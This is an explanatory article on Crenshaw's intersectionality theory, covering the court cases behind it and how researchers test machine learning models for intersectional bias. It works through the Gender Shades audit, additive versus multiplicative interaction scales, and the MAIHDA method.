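# Intersectionality theory and bias in machine learning models

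## Crenshaw's argument and the hypotheses drawn from it

Intersectionality is the thesis that disadvantages tied to categories such as race and sex can combine into forms that people miss when they examine each category alone. The American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), where she based her argument for the thesis on how US courts had handled job discrimination suits by Black women. Machine learning researchers took up the idea in the late 2010s. They ask whether a model that seems fair to women as a group and to Black people as a group can still fail Black women, and how to detect such failures.

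Crenshaw's evidence comes from three lawsuits brought under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers from discriminating by race, sex and certain other characteristics. These characteristics are called protected attributes, a term also used for the dataset columns that record them.

### Three lawsuits

In DeGraffenreid v. General Motors, five Black women sued over layoffs at the company's assembly plant in St. Louis, where the most recently hired workers were laid off first. Crenshaw writes that General Motors hired no Black women before 1964 and that every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in the recession that followed. According to the Eighth Circuit's appeal opinion, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970. It hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in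 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974 the company cut the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378, and the layoffs extended to workers hired in 1968. All the Black women in production lost their jobs, while the janitor kept hers.

The women argued that the seniority rule carried the old exclusion forward. In May 1976 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri rejected their sex discrimination claim in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976). General Motors had employed women for years before the Civil Rights Act, so the court saw no past exclusion of women for the rule to perpetuate. But those women were white. Until 1970 the company kept women off most of the assembly line but let some work in the "cushion room", which produced seats and upholstery, and no Black woman worked there. The court thought the race claim viable but wanted to merge it with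 another suit against the company, and dismissed it when the judge in that suit refused. The plaintiffs objected that theirs was not purely a race claim. The court answered that they could sue over race or over sex, "but not a combination of both".

Crenshaw arrived at the idea of intersectionality in the late 1980s while studying this case, according to Michigan Public's *A legal scholar and 'Backtalker' defends critical race theory* (2026), which wrongly places it in the Supreme Court. The case went no higher than the Eighth Circuit, which did not "subscribe entirely" to the lower court's reasoning. After two new Supreme Court opinions, the Eighth Circuit upheld part of the dismissal on other grounds and reversed the rest.

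The second plaintiff, Tommie Moore, worked for Hughes Helicopters in California and alleged that the company passed over Black women for supervisory and upper-level craft jobs. She wanted to bring a class action, a suit in which one plaintiff represents many people, on behalf of women and Black employees generally. The trial court refused to let her, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters, Inc.* (1983). The trial court doubted that she could represent white women because she had complained to the federal employment agency only of discrimination as a Black woman. It also doubted that she could represent Black men because, on its reading of her testimony, she did not believe that Hughes discriminated against them in choosing supervisors.

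The refusal deprived Moore of her best evidence. She claimed disparate impact, meaning that a practice that does not mention race or sex harms a protected group more than others, and plaintiffs prove such claims with statistics. In June 1979, women held 8 of the 435 jobs in the top labor grades at Hughes. Moore could not rely on that number because she represented only Black women.

In Payne v. Travenol, the courts excluded Black men from the class that Black women represented. Until 1968, Travenol's pharmaceutical plant in Cleveland, Mississippi, had the state employment service refer only women for assembler jobs and only men for better-paid jobs as material handlers. Willie Mae Payne and two other Black plaintiffs sued in 1972 on behalf of all Black employees and applicants. Payne later added a charge of sex discrimination, the one male plaintiff withdrew for religious reasons, and in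 1974 the district court removed Black men from the class. It later found that Travenol had discriminated by race and sex, but Black men had no share in the remedy. The Fifth Circuit upheld the exclusion in *Payne v. Travenol Laboratories, Inc* (1982) because Black men stood to lose if the women proved that men got the better jobs at women's expense. The court added that judges should not lightly refuse a Black woman's request to represent all Black people and all women, and that nothing inherent prevents her from doing so where an employer favors white men over both groups.

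These look like opposite errors. In DeGraffenreid, the court treated Black women as so similar to other women that the hiring of white women answered their complaint. In Moore, the court treated them as too different from white women to represent them, and in Payne, as too different from Black men. Crenshaw concedes that objecting both to treating Black women the same and to treating them differently sounds inconsistent. She answers that the objections conflict only if one assumes that Black women's claims must all run in a single direction. In statistical terms, the DeGraffenreid court pooled Black women into a larger group, which hid their situation, and the Moore court separated them, which left too few to count.

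### One axis at a time

Crenshaw traces the rulings to what she calls the single-axis framework, the practice of considering disadvantage along one axis at a time. An axis is a dimension of social classification, such as race, gender, age or disability. She argues that, even without intending harm, judges in race cases tend to picture Black people who have no disadvantage besides race, and judges in sex cases tend to picture women who have none besides sex. They then treat white women's experience as the standard for sex discrimination, and the experience of Black men or of better-off Black people as the standard for race discrimination. The counterpart in machine learning is single-axis analysis, which measures bias by one attribute at a time, for example by comparing all women with all men.

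The same habit shapes the "but for" test that Crenshaw finds in discrimination law. A plaintiff must show that the employer would have treated her differently but for her sex, or but for her race. If an employer rejects everyone who is Black and everyone who is female, a white woman passes the test, since she would have got the job as a white man. A Black woman can prove neither sex nor race discrimination, because she would still have been rejected as a Black man or as a white woman. If an employer rejects only Black women, the test works, since changing either attribute changes the result, but the company's overall records on women and on Black workers may both look respectable.

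Crenshaw illustrates who gets left behind by describing a basement that holds everyone disadvantaged by race, sex, class, sexual preference, age or physical ability. They stand on one another's shoulders, with those who have the most disadvantages at the bottom and those who have only one at the top, their heads brushing the ceiling. The people above, who have no disadvantages, open a hatch for anyone who can say that but for the ceiling she too would be upstairs. Only those directly underneath can climb through.

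Crenshaw's better-known image, a road intersection, is about causes. In 1988, as a graduate student at the University of Wisconsin, she sketched a diagram of one to explain how race, class and gender overlap, according to Fresh Air's *Kimberlé Williams Crenshaw's path from 'Backtalker' to legal scholar*. In the article, discrimination flows through the intersection like traffic, from any direction. One car or several at once may hit a Black woman standing there, and the skid marks do not always show which driver injured her. If the ambulance comes only after someone identifies the driver, she goes untreated.

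Crenshaw then drops the metaphor and distinguishes four ways in which Black women can experience discrimination:

- in ways similar to white women;
- in ways very similar to Black men;
- as double discrimination, the combined effect of practices that discriminate by race and practices that discriminate by sex;
- as Black women, in a form that is not the sum of race and sex discrimination.

A hypothetical example shows how double discrimination differs from discrimination against Black women as such. Suppose an employer rejects 10 percent of white men, 20 percent of white women and 25 percent of Black men. Being a woman adds 10 points among white applicants, and being Black adds 15 points among men. Adding both effects to the 10 percent rate for white men gives an expected rejection rate of 35 percent for Black women, called the additive expectation. The interaction is the difference between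 their actual rate and this expectation. If the employer rejects 50 percent of Black women, the interaction is 15 points. Double discrimination leaves an interaction of about zero, while discrimination against Black women as such would normally produce a nonzero one. If the employer rejects 20 percent of Black women, the same as white women, the interaction is minus 15 points, even though Black women still do worse than white men.

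Nine pages earlier, Crenshaw had made a stronger statement, that the intersectional experience "is greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Read as a claim about quantities, this conflicts with her own list, which includes double discrimination, a sum that she says happens often. She was probably making a different point, since the sentence comes in a passage where she argues that feminist and antiracist thinkers cannot repair their theories merely by inserting Black women into an unchanged framework. On either reading, she does not predict that the combined effect is always more than the sum, so a model whose errors are additive does not contradict her.

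This flexibility makes the theory hard to refute as a whole, because nearly any bad result for Black women fits one of the four patterns. Researchers can still test whether a particular pattern appears in a particular system. Crenshaw does not estimate how common each pattern is. She studies how judges interpreted the claims, calls her review of the cases cursory, and does not claim to know the circumstances behind them.

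### King and Collins

Black women had made related arguments for a century. The sociologist Deborah King (1988), in *Multiple Jeopardy, Multiple Consciousness*, quotes Anna Julia Cooper on facing both "a woman question and a race problem" near the end of the nineteenth century, and credits the activist Frances Beale with the term "double jeopardy" in 1972. King objects that most people who use the terms double and triple jeopardy just add racism, sexism and classism together. She proposes "multiple jeopardy", in which the oppressions multiply and the weight of each depends on the setting.

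King's own tables support the second half of that claim better than the first. In 1984 the median income was $16,467 for white men, $9,448 for Black men, $6,949 for white women and $6,164 for Black women. Subtracting both the race gap among men and the sex gap among white people from white men's income gives an expected income of minus $70 for Black women. Applying the two gaps as ratios instead gives about $3,990. On this measure, the combined penalty was therefore smaller than either formula implies. In 1979 figures, Black women without a high school diploma had lower incomes than white women without one ($3,618 against $3,961), but Black women with a bachelor's degree had higher incomes than white women with one ($10,692 against $9,134). King herself concludes that Black women are not consistently in the lowest position.

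Patricia Hill Collins (1990), in *Black Feminist Thought in the Matrix of Domination*, also rejects additive models, but on different grounds. She treats race, class and gender as parts of one historical structure of power, the matrix of domination, in which each system depends on the others to function. "Matrix" here does not mean a table with a cell for every combination of attributes. Few people within this structure are purely victims or purely oppressors. White women, in her example, are penalized for their gender but privileged by their race.

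### Two problems already visible in 1989

The district court in DeGraffenreid feared that recognizing Black women as a class would open a Pandora's box of new protected groups, created by "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The number of groups does grow quickly, since six attributes with two values each make 64 combinations and ten make 1,024, and counting more than two races adds more. Crenshaw replies in part that the objection is selective. White men who sue for reverse discrimination also complain as a compound group, since the alleged wrong affects neither white women nor Black men, and she found no court that had rejected their claims for that reason. She also rejects the idea that relief should wait until a class is officially recognized, which she compares to a doctor treating a crash victim only if medical insurance recognizes the injury. Some courts agreed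 that Title VII protects Black women, including the Fifth Circuit in Jefferies v. Harris Community Action Association (1980), which she cites. These replies address the legal objection better than the practical problem, because whoever audits a model still has to decide which groups to check.

Moore's case shows a related difficulty, which is that finer groups contain fewer people. The Ninth Circuit records that Black women made up 4.9 percent of the bargaining unit on average and held 2 of 91 first-level supervisor posts in June 1979. A proportional share would have been four or five. If the posts had been filled by chance at that rate, Black women would have held two or fewer about 17 percent of the time, so the shortfall is weak evidence of discrimination.

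The top labor grades are more striking. Black women held none of the 435 jobs, when a 4.9 percent share would have meant about 21, and chance is very unlikely to produce that gap. But the court insisted on counting only qualified candidates, and it cited Los Angeles figures in which Black women were 0.2 percent of workers in comparable jobs. At that rate, the expected number is below one, and a zero would occur about 42 percent of the time. Moore therefore lost partly because the numbers were small and partly because of the comparison the court used. If other Los Angeles employers also kept Black women out of such jobs, the 0.2 percent figure already reflected the exclusion she was trying to prove. Statisticians now have better methods for small groups than Moore had.

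### From courts to models

A machine learning model learns its behavior from examples, called training data. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as applicants to interview and applicants to reject, and its error rate is the share of cases it gets wrong. A fairness metric measures how unequally a model treats or serves different groups, for instance by the gap between its error rates for women and for men. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next words. People use these models to write, answer questions and, increasingly, assess other people.

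Standard fairness checks resemble the court's reasoning in DeGraffenreid. They define a few protected groups, typically by a single attribute, and compare a statistic across them. As *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out, a model can pass the checks for race and gender and still discriminate severely against Black women. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) makes the same point about image recognition and gives a reason to check for bias early. Developers often build new models from existing ones, so the new models may inherit bias that nobody noticed.

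The idea changed as it moved between fields. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) kept the social theory, describing intersectionality as a way of analyzing interlocking systems of power and oppression before proposing metrics and a learning algorithm. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) criticized research on machine learning fairness for considering, at best, additive combinations of single classes, such as white and male. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adopts a shorter definition from Gohar and Cheng (2023), in which interaction among dimensions of identity produces differing levels of discrimination for different subgroups. This definition leaves out power and law, is easier to measure, and covers subgroups that a system favors as well as those it penalizes.

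Measuring an intersectional bias can be simple. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes BARP, a statistical method that estimates evaluators' biases from the scores they give. To test for a bias specific to Black women, the analyst adds a variable equal to 1 for Black women and 0 for everyone else, and BARP estimates a separate bias for it. If the model already has terms for race and sex, an estimate near zero means that those two terms were enough to account for the evaluators' bias toward Black women.

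Researchers are less settled on what a positive result would confirm. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) distinguishes an additive model of intersectionality, in which oppression accumulates, from an interactive one. It classes most AI work as additive because that work measures disparities across predefined subgroups. This seems a little unfair, since an audit can measure outcomes for Black women directly without assuming anything about whether effects add. *ABLEIST* (2025), a study of disability bias in hiring scenarios generated by language models, found that several harms increased significantly when marginalized identities intersected, and treats this as validation of intersectionality theory. An increase alone cannot validate the theory, because the additive model predicts one too. A better test would compare the increase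 with the one the additive model predicts, though even a clear difference would support only one of Crenshaw's four patterns.

Much of the research on models comes down to five hypotheses, and Crenshaw is not equally responsible for all of them.

- Averages over single categories hide the worst-served group. This effect, called masking, is Crenshaw's own point about DeGraffenreid. Machine learning researchers moved it from hiring records to error rates.
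- The separate effects of race and gender do not predict the combined one. Crenshaw holds that this is sometimes true, and King objects to additive accounts in general. Later researchers turned it into a numerical test.
- The default "woman" is white and the default "Black person" is male. Crenshaw finds these defaults in law and politics, and King finds them in scholarship. Others inferred that language models would pick them up from human writing.
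- The direction of harm varies by setting, so that an intersectional group, meaning people who share a combination of attributes, may do worse than expected in one task and better in another. This owes more to King and Collins than to Crenshaw, whose four patterns are all patterns of harm. Psychologists have pursued it as well: The Conversation's *Intersectionality* reports research in which people from several minority groups face distinct advantages as well as disadvantages.
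- Nobody can vary one attribute and hold the rest fixed. The opposite assumption, separability, underlies the counterfactual test, which changes only the signal of one attribute, such as a name on a résumé, and compares the model's outputs. Crenshaw's attack on the "but for" test leans toward this hypothesis, but others derived it, and philosophers still dispute it.

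## What single-category averages hide, and whether effects add up

The hypothesis about masking is easily confused with the one about effects adding up. A 2017 audit of commercial face software helps distinguish them, because the same four error rates bear on both. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Each product labeled photographed faces as male or female.

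### The Gender Shades audit

At the time, test sets of faces contained mostly lighter-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru checked two. IJB-A, a US government benchmark whose makers had aimed for geographic diversity, was 79.6 percent lighter-skinned, and Adience, a benchmark for age and gender classification, was 86.2 percent. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4 percent of IJB-A and 7.4 percent of Adience, so a product could get many of them wrong and still score well.

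The two researchers therefore assembled the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked countries where women hold many seats and where most people's skin is toward either the light or the dark end of the range. Official portraits are an easy test because the sitters cooperate and hold a steady pose.

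The researchers sorted the faces by skin type instead of race because people who identify as Black in the US vary widely in skin color, and because racial categories differ between countries and change over time. A dermatologist decided each face's type on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, a tool for judging skin cancer risk. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The researchers assigned gender based on names, titles and appearance, and used two categories because the products offered no others. "Darker women" in this audit is therefore a category of appearance that overlaps with, but is not the same as, Crenshaw's category of Black women.

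All three products made the most mistakes on darker women.

| Error rate (percent) | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker faces | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter faces | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
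| Lighter men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which is ordinarily the share of wrong answers among all faces given a particular label. The figures for IBM's product are consistent only if the error rate is instead the share of each group's faces that the product got wrong, so the arithmetic below uses that definition.

Photo quality could also explain the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were of comparable resolution and the range of skin types was widest. The error rates for darker women there were 23.8 percent for Microsoft, 36.0 percent for Face++ and 33.1 percent for IBM, close to the rates in the full benchmark, and Microsoft misclassified only darker women. The comparison with lighter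 South Africans is shaky, because the subset includes only about 27 lighter women and 64 lighter men. The comparison between darker women and darker men uses larger groups, about 150 and 190 people, and IBM's error rates for them were 33.1 and 5.7 percent. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go along with facial geometry or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the vendors' training data, so they do not attribute the errors to skin color alone. The vendors had not disclosed that data.

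The vendors quickly reduced these errors. In a follow-up audit published in 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested newer versions of the three products on the same benchmark and found error rates for darker women of about 1.5 percent for Microsoft, 4.1 percent for Face++ and 17 percent for IBM. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit did not cover, misclassified 31 and 22.5 percent of darker women. IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire features that infer gender from a face. The 2017 figures don't show how current products perform, but they remain an unusually clear example of what single-category averages hide.

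### Masking

The benchmark contains about 271 darker women and 296 lighter women. IBM's product got about 94 of the darker women and 21 of the lighter women wrong, for an average error rate of 20.3 percent (115 of 567). This average understates the error rate for darker women by 14 points and overstates it for lighter women by 13, an effect called masking. The 22.4 percent average for darker faces also masks differences, because it combines darker women with darker men.

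How much an average hides depends on who is in the test set. If IBM's error rates for the four subgroups had stayed the same on a test set with IJB-A's mix of people, its error rate for women would have been 12.0 percent instead of 20.3, and its overall error rate 5.1 percent instead of 12.1.

Averages can also hide gaps that run in opposite directions. *Intersectional Divergence* (2025) examines models that predict a number instead of a category, using datasets that include COMPAS, which covers US criminal defendants. Across all defendants, the model made larger errors for the racially privileged group, but among men it made larger errors for the unprivileged group. The opposite racial gaps among men and women partly cancel in the overall figure, which understates both.

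An average hides the worst-served group whenever the groups inside it differ, even if the effects of race and gender simply add up. If IBM's error rate for darker women had been 18.8 percent, the sum predicted by the separate effects of gender and skin type, the average for women would have been 12.7 percent and would still have hidden the higher rate for darker women. Gender Shades demonstrated this masking thoroughly, but Buolamwini and Gebru did not compare their results with an additive prediction.

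An additive model can also hide a disadvantaged group. Holman and Walker (2020), in *Understanding unequal ageing*, describe a study of referrals for cardiac catheterization, a procedure for examining the heart. The researchers estimated separate effects for race and sex, and concluded that Black patients and women were less likely to be referred. When the analysis allowed race and sex to interact, only Black women had lower odds of referral. The additive model had attributed Black women's disadvantage to Black patients and women in general.

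### Worse than each part is not worse than the sum

Auditors of language models often call a result intersectional when a combination of identities fares worse than each identity does alone. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, point out that effects that simply add up can also pass this test. They imagine a model that judges the mental state of invented people. Compared with a Hindu man, being a woman raises the anxiety rating by three points, and being Muslim raises the depression rating by four. If the effects only add, a Muslim woman scores three points higher on anxiety and four higher on depression, which by Pythagoras's theorem puts her five points from the Hindu man. An auditor flags her because five is more than three or four, even though the effects of gender and religion don't interact. The test can also miss real interactions, because two effects in opposite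 directions may nearly cancel.

To measure how often the test gives false positives, Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets from real model answers, keeping the effect of each attribute but removing every interaction. Each dataset had 738 pairs of identities to check. Combined with the usual significance check, which shuffles identity labels at random, the test wrongly flagged an average of 66 pairs per dataset. Their own method, which compares each pair with the sum of its two identities' separate effects, wrongly flagged an average of 0.09.

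The difference also appears in real audits. When 13 openly available language models answered 82 questionnaire items about each of 10,000 invented Indian people, the usual test flagged 7.1 percent of the pairs, even with a corrected significance check, while the comparison with the sum flagged 3.0 percent. Of the 52 pairs per model that the usual test flagged, the comparison with the sum also flagged only about nine. The interactions that remained were mostly between gender identity and sexual orientation, and this interaction was the largest in every model.

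Other audits report gaps larger than the attributes' independent effects predict. One is *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), which examined how language models pitch explanations to science and engineering students in India and the US. But a fair amount of what auditors have called intersectional bias is probably two separate biases added together. Although that doesn't reduce the harm to the person affected, it matters for repair, because removing two biases that merely add also removes their combined effect.

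### Three ways to combine two effects

Whether two effects interact can depend on whether they are measured in percentage points, as in the previous section, or as ratios. That section's imaginary employer rejects 10 percent of white men, 20 percent of white women, 25 percent of Black men and 50 percent of Black women. There is an interaction in percentage points, because adding the separate effects of race and gender gives a rate of 35 percent for Black women, 15 points below the actual rate. There is no interaction in ratios, because being a woman doubles the rejection rate among white applicants, being Black multiplies it by 2.5 among men, and 10 percent times 2 times 2.5 is exactly 50 percent.

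A third option uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A rate of 20 percent means odds of 0.25. Multiplying the effects on the odds gives an expected rate of about 43 percent for the same employer, between the other two.

IBM's error rates pull the three scales much further apart. Lighter men, at 0.3 percent, are the starting point.

- **Differences.** Being a woman adds 6.8 points among lighter faces, and darker skin adds 11.7 points among men. The expected rate for darker women is 0.3 + 6.8 + 11.7 = 18.8 percent.
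- **Ratios.** Being a woman multiplies the error rate by about 24, and darker skin multiplies it by 40. The expected rate is 284 percent, which is impossible.
- **Odds.** The odds of an error are 0.0030 for lighter men, 0.076 for lighter women and 0.136 for darker men. Multiplying the two effects gives odds of about 3.5 for darker women, or a rate of 78 percent.

The actual rate was 34.7 percent, which is 15.9 percentage points above the sum but less than half the rate predicted from the odds. An analyst who compares it with the sum can correctly report that the disadvantages of gender and skin type reinforce each other, while one who uses the odds can correctly report that they dampen each other.

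| Darker women's error rate (percent) | Actual | Expected from differences | Expected from ratios | Expected from odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7 | 18.8 | 284 | 78 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 7.7 | undefined | undefined |

Face++ is the only vendor for which the choice of scale makes no difference, because darker women did far worse than expected on every scale. Its published error rates are slightly inconsistent. The rates for lighter women and lighter men average 3.1 percent, but the audit gives 4.7 percent for lighter faces. If 4.7 percent is correct, the rate for lighter women was probably closer to 10 percent, and the three expected rates for darker women are between 8 and 10 percent, still far below the observed 34.5 percent.

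The Face++ pattern may simply reflect how these products turn scores into labels. They compute a score for each face and call it male or female depending on which side of a cutoff the score falls. Buolamwini and Gebru complain that the vendors did not let customers move the cutoff. If darker skin pushed scores toward "male", the error rate would rise for women and stay the same or fall slightly for men. This is consistent with Face++'s error rates of 0.7 percent for darker men and 0.8 percent for lighter men.

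Microsoft's product made no errors on lighter men, so the ratio and odds calculations would require dividing by zero. IBM's made only one error on 385 lighter men, or 0.3 percent. With two errors, the odds calculation would predict an error rate of about 67 percent for darker women instead of 78, while the additive prediction would barely change. IBM's actual error rate for darker women is above the additive prediction by about four standard errors, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, and below the odds prediction by just under two. The evidence that IBM's errors combine less than multiplicatively therefore depends heavily on one photograph.

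The disagreement between scales is general. Let *a* be the rate for the baseline group, and *b* and *c* the rates for the two groups that each differ from it in one attribute. For the group that differs in both, the predicted rate is *b* + *c* − *a* if the effects add and *bc*/*a* if they multiply. The second prediction minus the first is (*b* − *a*)(*c* − *a*)/*a*, which is zero only when at least one attribute makes no difference. So if both attributes matter, the results must show an interaction on at least one of these scales. A reported interaction is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst states the scale.

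Differences suit questions about how many people are harmed. Among 1,000 darker women, IBM's product would make about 159 more errors than the separate effects of gender and skin tone account for, and someone deciding where to direct effort needs that number. Ratios suit comparisons of risks that are rare in every group, but the result depends on whether the analyst counts errors or correct labels. IBM's product labeled 99.7 percent of lighter men correctly, 92.9 percent of lighter women and 88.0 percent of darker men. Multiplying the ratios for gender and skin tone predicts 82.0 percent for darker women, so their actual figure of 65.3 percent is much worse than expected. The same calculation with error rates predicts an impossible 284 percent, which makes darker women appear to do better than expected.

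Odds lead to the same conclusion whether one counts errors or successes, and predictions based on them never exceed 100 percent. They are also the default in logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, which probably explains their popularity better than any theoretical argument. But a shortfall in odds is hard to translate into a number of people harmed, so differences in rates are usually better for questions about harm. Rahul and colleagues also use differences, citing Crenshaw's phrase about the sum of racism and sexism, though they call this a working definition and not the theory's own.

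Inconsistent terminology makes this subject harder to follow. Social scientists often speak of "multiplicative" interaction because software tests for it by multiplying two variables. In an ordinary linear regression, the resulting term measures a departure from the sum of the separate effects. In a logistic regression it measures a departure from the product of the odds, which is why Holman and Walker urge caution in interpreting it. Read literally, King's claim that oppressions multiply could mean that there is no interaction at all on the ratio scale. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025) uses "interactive" in another sense, for work that changes how an image generator depicts one axis and looks for side effects on the others.

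### MAIHDA

An analyst can do these calculations by hand when there are two attributes. Health researchers often have five, with several categories each, which makes hundreds of groups of very uneven size. Many of them use multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). "Discriminatory" here refers to how well group membership separates people who have a condition from people who do not, rather than to prejudice.

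Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, explain the procedure. The analyst first sorts people into strata, one for each combination of attributes, and then fits two models. The null model contains no attributes:

*y* = overall average + *u* + *e*

Here *y* is a person's outcome, *u* is how far the average for that person's stratum is from the overall average, and *e* is how far the person's outcome is from the stratum average. The variance partition coefficient is the share of the total variance that lies between strata. It ranges from zero, when knowing a person's stratum does not help predict their outcome, to 100 percent, when the stratum determines the outcome.

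The main-effects model adds a separate effect for each category of each attribute, but none for combinations of categories. The term *u* now measures how far a stratum lies from the value predicted by adding those effects. If the effects are additive, the variance of *u* falls to about zero. The proportional drop in this variance from the null model to the main-effects model is the additive share of the differences between strata, and the remainder is the interaction share.

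In *Socioeconomic differences in body mass index in Spain*, Hernández-Yumar, Wemrell and colleagues (2018) applied the method to the body mass index of 14,190 adults. They divided the adults into 108 strata, two of them empty, by combining two genders, three age groups, three income levels, three education levels and whether a person lived alone. In the null model, the variance was 2.55 between strata and 18.10 within them, so strata accounted for 12.4 percent of the total. Adding the separate effects of these characteristics cut the variance between strata to 0.35, so the additive share of that variance was 86 percent and the interaction share was 14 percent.

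That looks like a small role for interaction, and only nine strata departed conclusively from the additive prediction. In one of the nine, women aged 36 to 64 who lived with others and had low income and low education were 1.0 unit heavier than predicted. In another, women of the same age who also lived with others but had high income and high education were 1.2 units lighter than predicted. For a woman 1.6 meters tall, the 2.2 units between these departures come to about 5.6 kilograms, on top of the gap that the separate effects already predict. Evans and colleagues warn in their tutorial that the variance share, MAIHDA's headline number, can mask such departures because it is also an average, taken across all the strata. If 383 of 384 strata fit the additive pattern and one does not, the share will hardly change.

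The other statistical warning concerns shrinkage. The method pulls the estimate for each stratum toward the additive prediction, and it pulls harder on small strata because their averages are less reliable. The fraction of an observed departure from that prediction that remains is B / (B + W/n), where B is the variance between strata, W is the variance within strata, and n is the number of people in the stratum. With the Spanish figures, a stratum of 100 people keeps about 66 percent of its departure, a stratum of 30 keeps 37 percent, and a stratum of 10 keeps 16 percent. Shrinkage helps keep researchers from mistaking noise for a real interaction, but it can also remove most of a real interaction in a small group, which is often the group that intersectional researchers most want to study.

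In the Dutch study *Intersectional inequalities in mental health by education, income, gender, and age*, strata accounted for 5.0 percent of the variance in mental health scores in 2014, and for 0.1 percent after the model included the separate effects of each category. Taken at face value, this means the inequalities were almost perfectly additive. But the 53 strata held between 1 and 66 people each, and only 15 had 30 or more, so modest interactions would have been hard to detect.

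The interaction share also depends on what researchers measure. Hutchinson, Darko and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional inequality in general and central obesity*, sorted 452,339 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health database, into 320 strata by sex, age, ethnicity, household income and neighborhood deprivation. The interaction share was 26.5 percent for body mass index, 22.0 percent for the ratio of waist to height and 3.5 percent for fat mass index, which counts only body fat. The share is low for fat mass because women carry much more body fat than men, so sex alone makes the total variance between strata very large, and interactions are a small fraction of it. The variance that remained after removing the separate effects was about three times as large for fat mass (15.5) as for body mass index (4.9), so the low share does not mean that fat mass has the weakest interactions.

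The British and Spanish results are also hard to compare because they use different scales. Hutchinson and colleagues took logarithms of their measurements before fitting the models, and adding effects on a logarithmic scale is the same as multiplying them on the original one. Their 26.5 percent therefore measures departures from multiplied effects, while the Spanish 14 percent measures departures from added effects.

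For yes-or-no outcomes, MAIHDA uses logistic regression, so "additive" means additive in the logarithm of the odds. Evans and colleagues recommend calculating each stratum's predicted probability with and without its interaction, and reporting the difference. That difference is in percentage points, so readers can see how many people it concerns. The variance shares, however, stay on the log-odds scale.

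MAIHDA may transfer poorly to audits of language models. Rahul and colleagues ran it and other published methods on their interaction-free datasets, and each method raised at least one false alarm in at least 73 percent of the datasets, compared with 20 percent for their own method. The comparison is a little harsh because the answers were on questionnaire scales, where rounding creates small interactions, and because MAIHDA's designers did not build it to keep the chance of any false alarm across hundreds of tests below a fixed limit. Even so, an auditor who treats every stratum with a clear residual as a finding should expect some of those findings to be spurious.

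### What the interaction part means

Statisticians have also argued over how to read *u* in the main-effects model. In *Math versus meaning in MAIHDA*, Lizotte, Mahendran and colleagues (2020) simulated data with known interactions and checked what the method recovered. They concluded that the model's separate effects describe an artificial population where all strata are the same size, and that the interaction terms do not show which groups are better or worse off.

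IBM's error rates illustrate the second complaint. An additive model that weights the four groups equally and ignores shrinkage predicts an error rate of 30.7 percent for darker women, so their residual is 4.0 points. Lighter men also have a residual of 4.0 points, and the other two groups have residuals of minus 4.0. The earlier calculation started from lighter men and assigned the whole 15.9-point surplus to darker women, while this one spreads it evenly over the four groups. Lighter men are not at a disadvantage, with an error rate of 0.3 percent. Their residual is positive only because the additive model predicts minus 3.7 percent for them.

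Evans, Leckie and Merlo (2020), in *Multilevel versus Single-Level Regression for the Analysis of Multilevel Information*, replied that the method weights strata by how reliable their averages are, not equally. The result usually falls between counting every stratum equally and counting every person equally. They consider this an advantage because, if every person counts equally, the majority largely determines what "average" means, which intersectional research tries to avoid. To see whether the choice mattered, they reanalyzed an earlier study with a version of the model that counts people equally. The new interaction terms correlated with the old ones at 0.98, and no substantive conclusion changed.

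The reply answers the complaint about weights well, at least for that dataset. It answers the complaint about advantage and disadvantage less well, and the two sides seem closer on that point than the exchange suggests. Lizotte and colleagues say that analysts must combine the separate effects with the interaction terms before drawing conclusions about a group. The later tutorial by Evans and colleagues likewise notes that a large interaction term means only that a stratum departs from the additive prediction, not that it is worse off overall. A careful study will report both the total and the departure. *Clarifications on the intersectional MAIHDA approach* (Evans, Borrell and Bell, 2024) answers a newer critique by Wilkes and Karimi, who prefer conventional regression with explicit interaction terms.

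### What mostly additive results imply

Large additive shares are common in this literature, including outside health research. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, find that the opinions of real US survey respondents are also nearly additive, and note that this matches MAIHDA studies.

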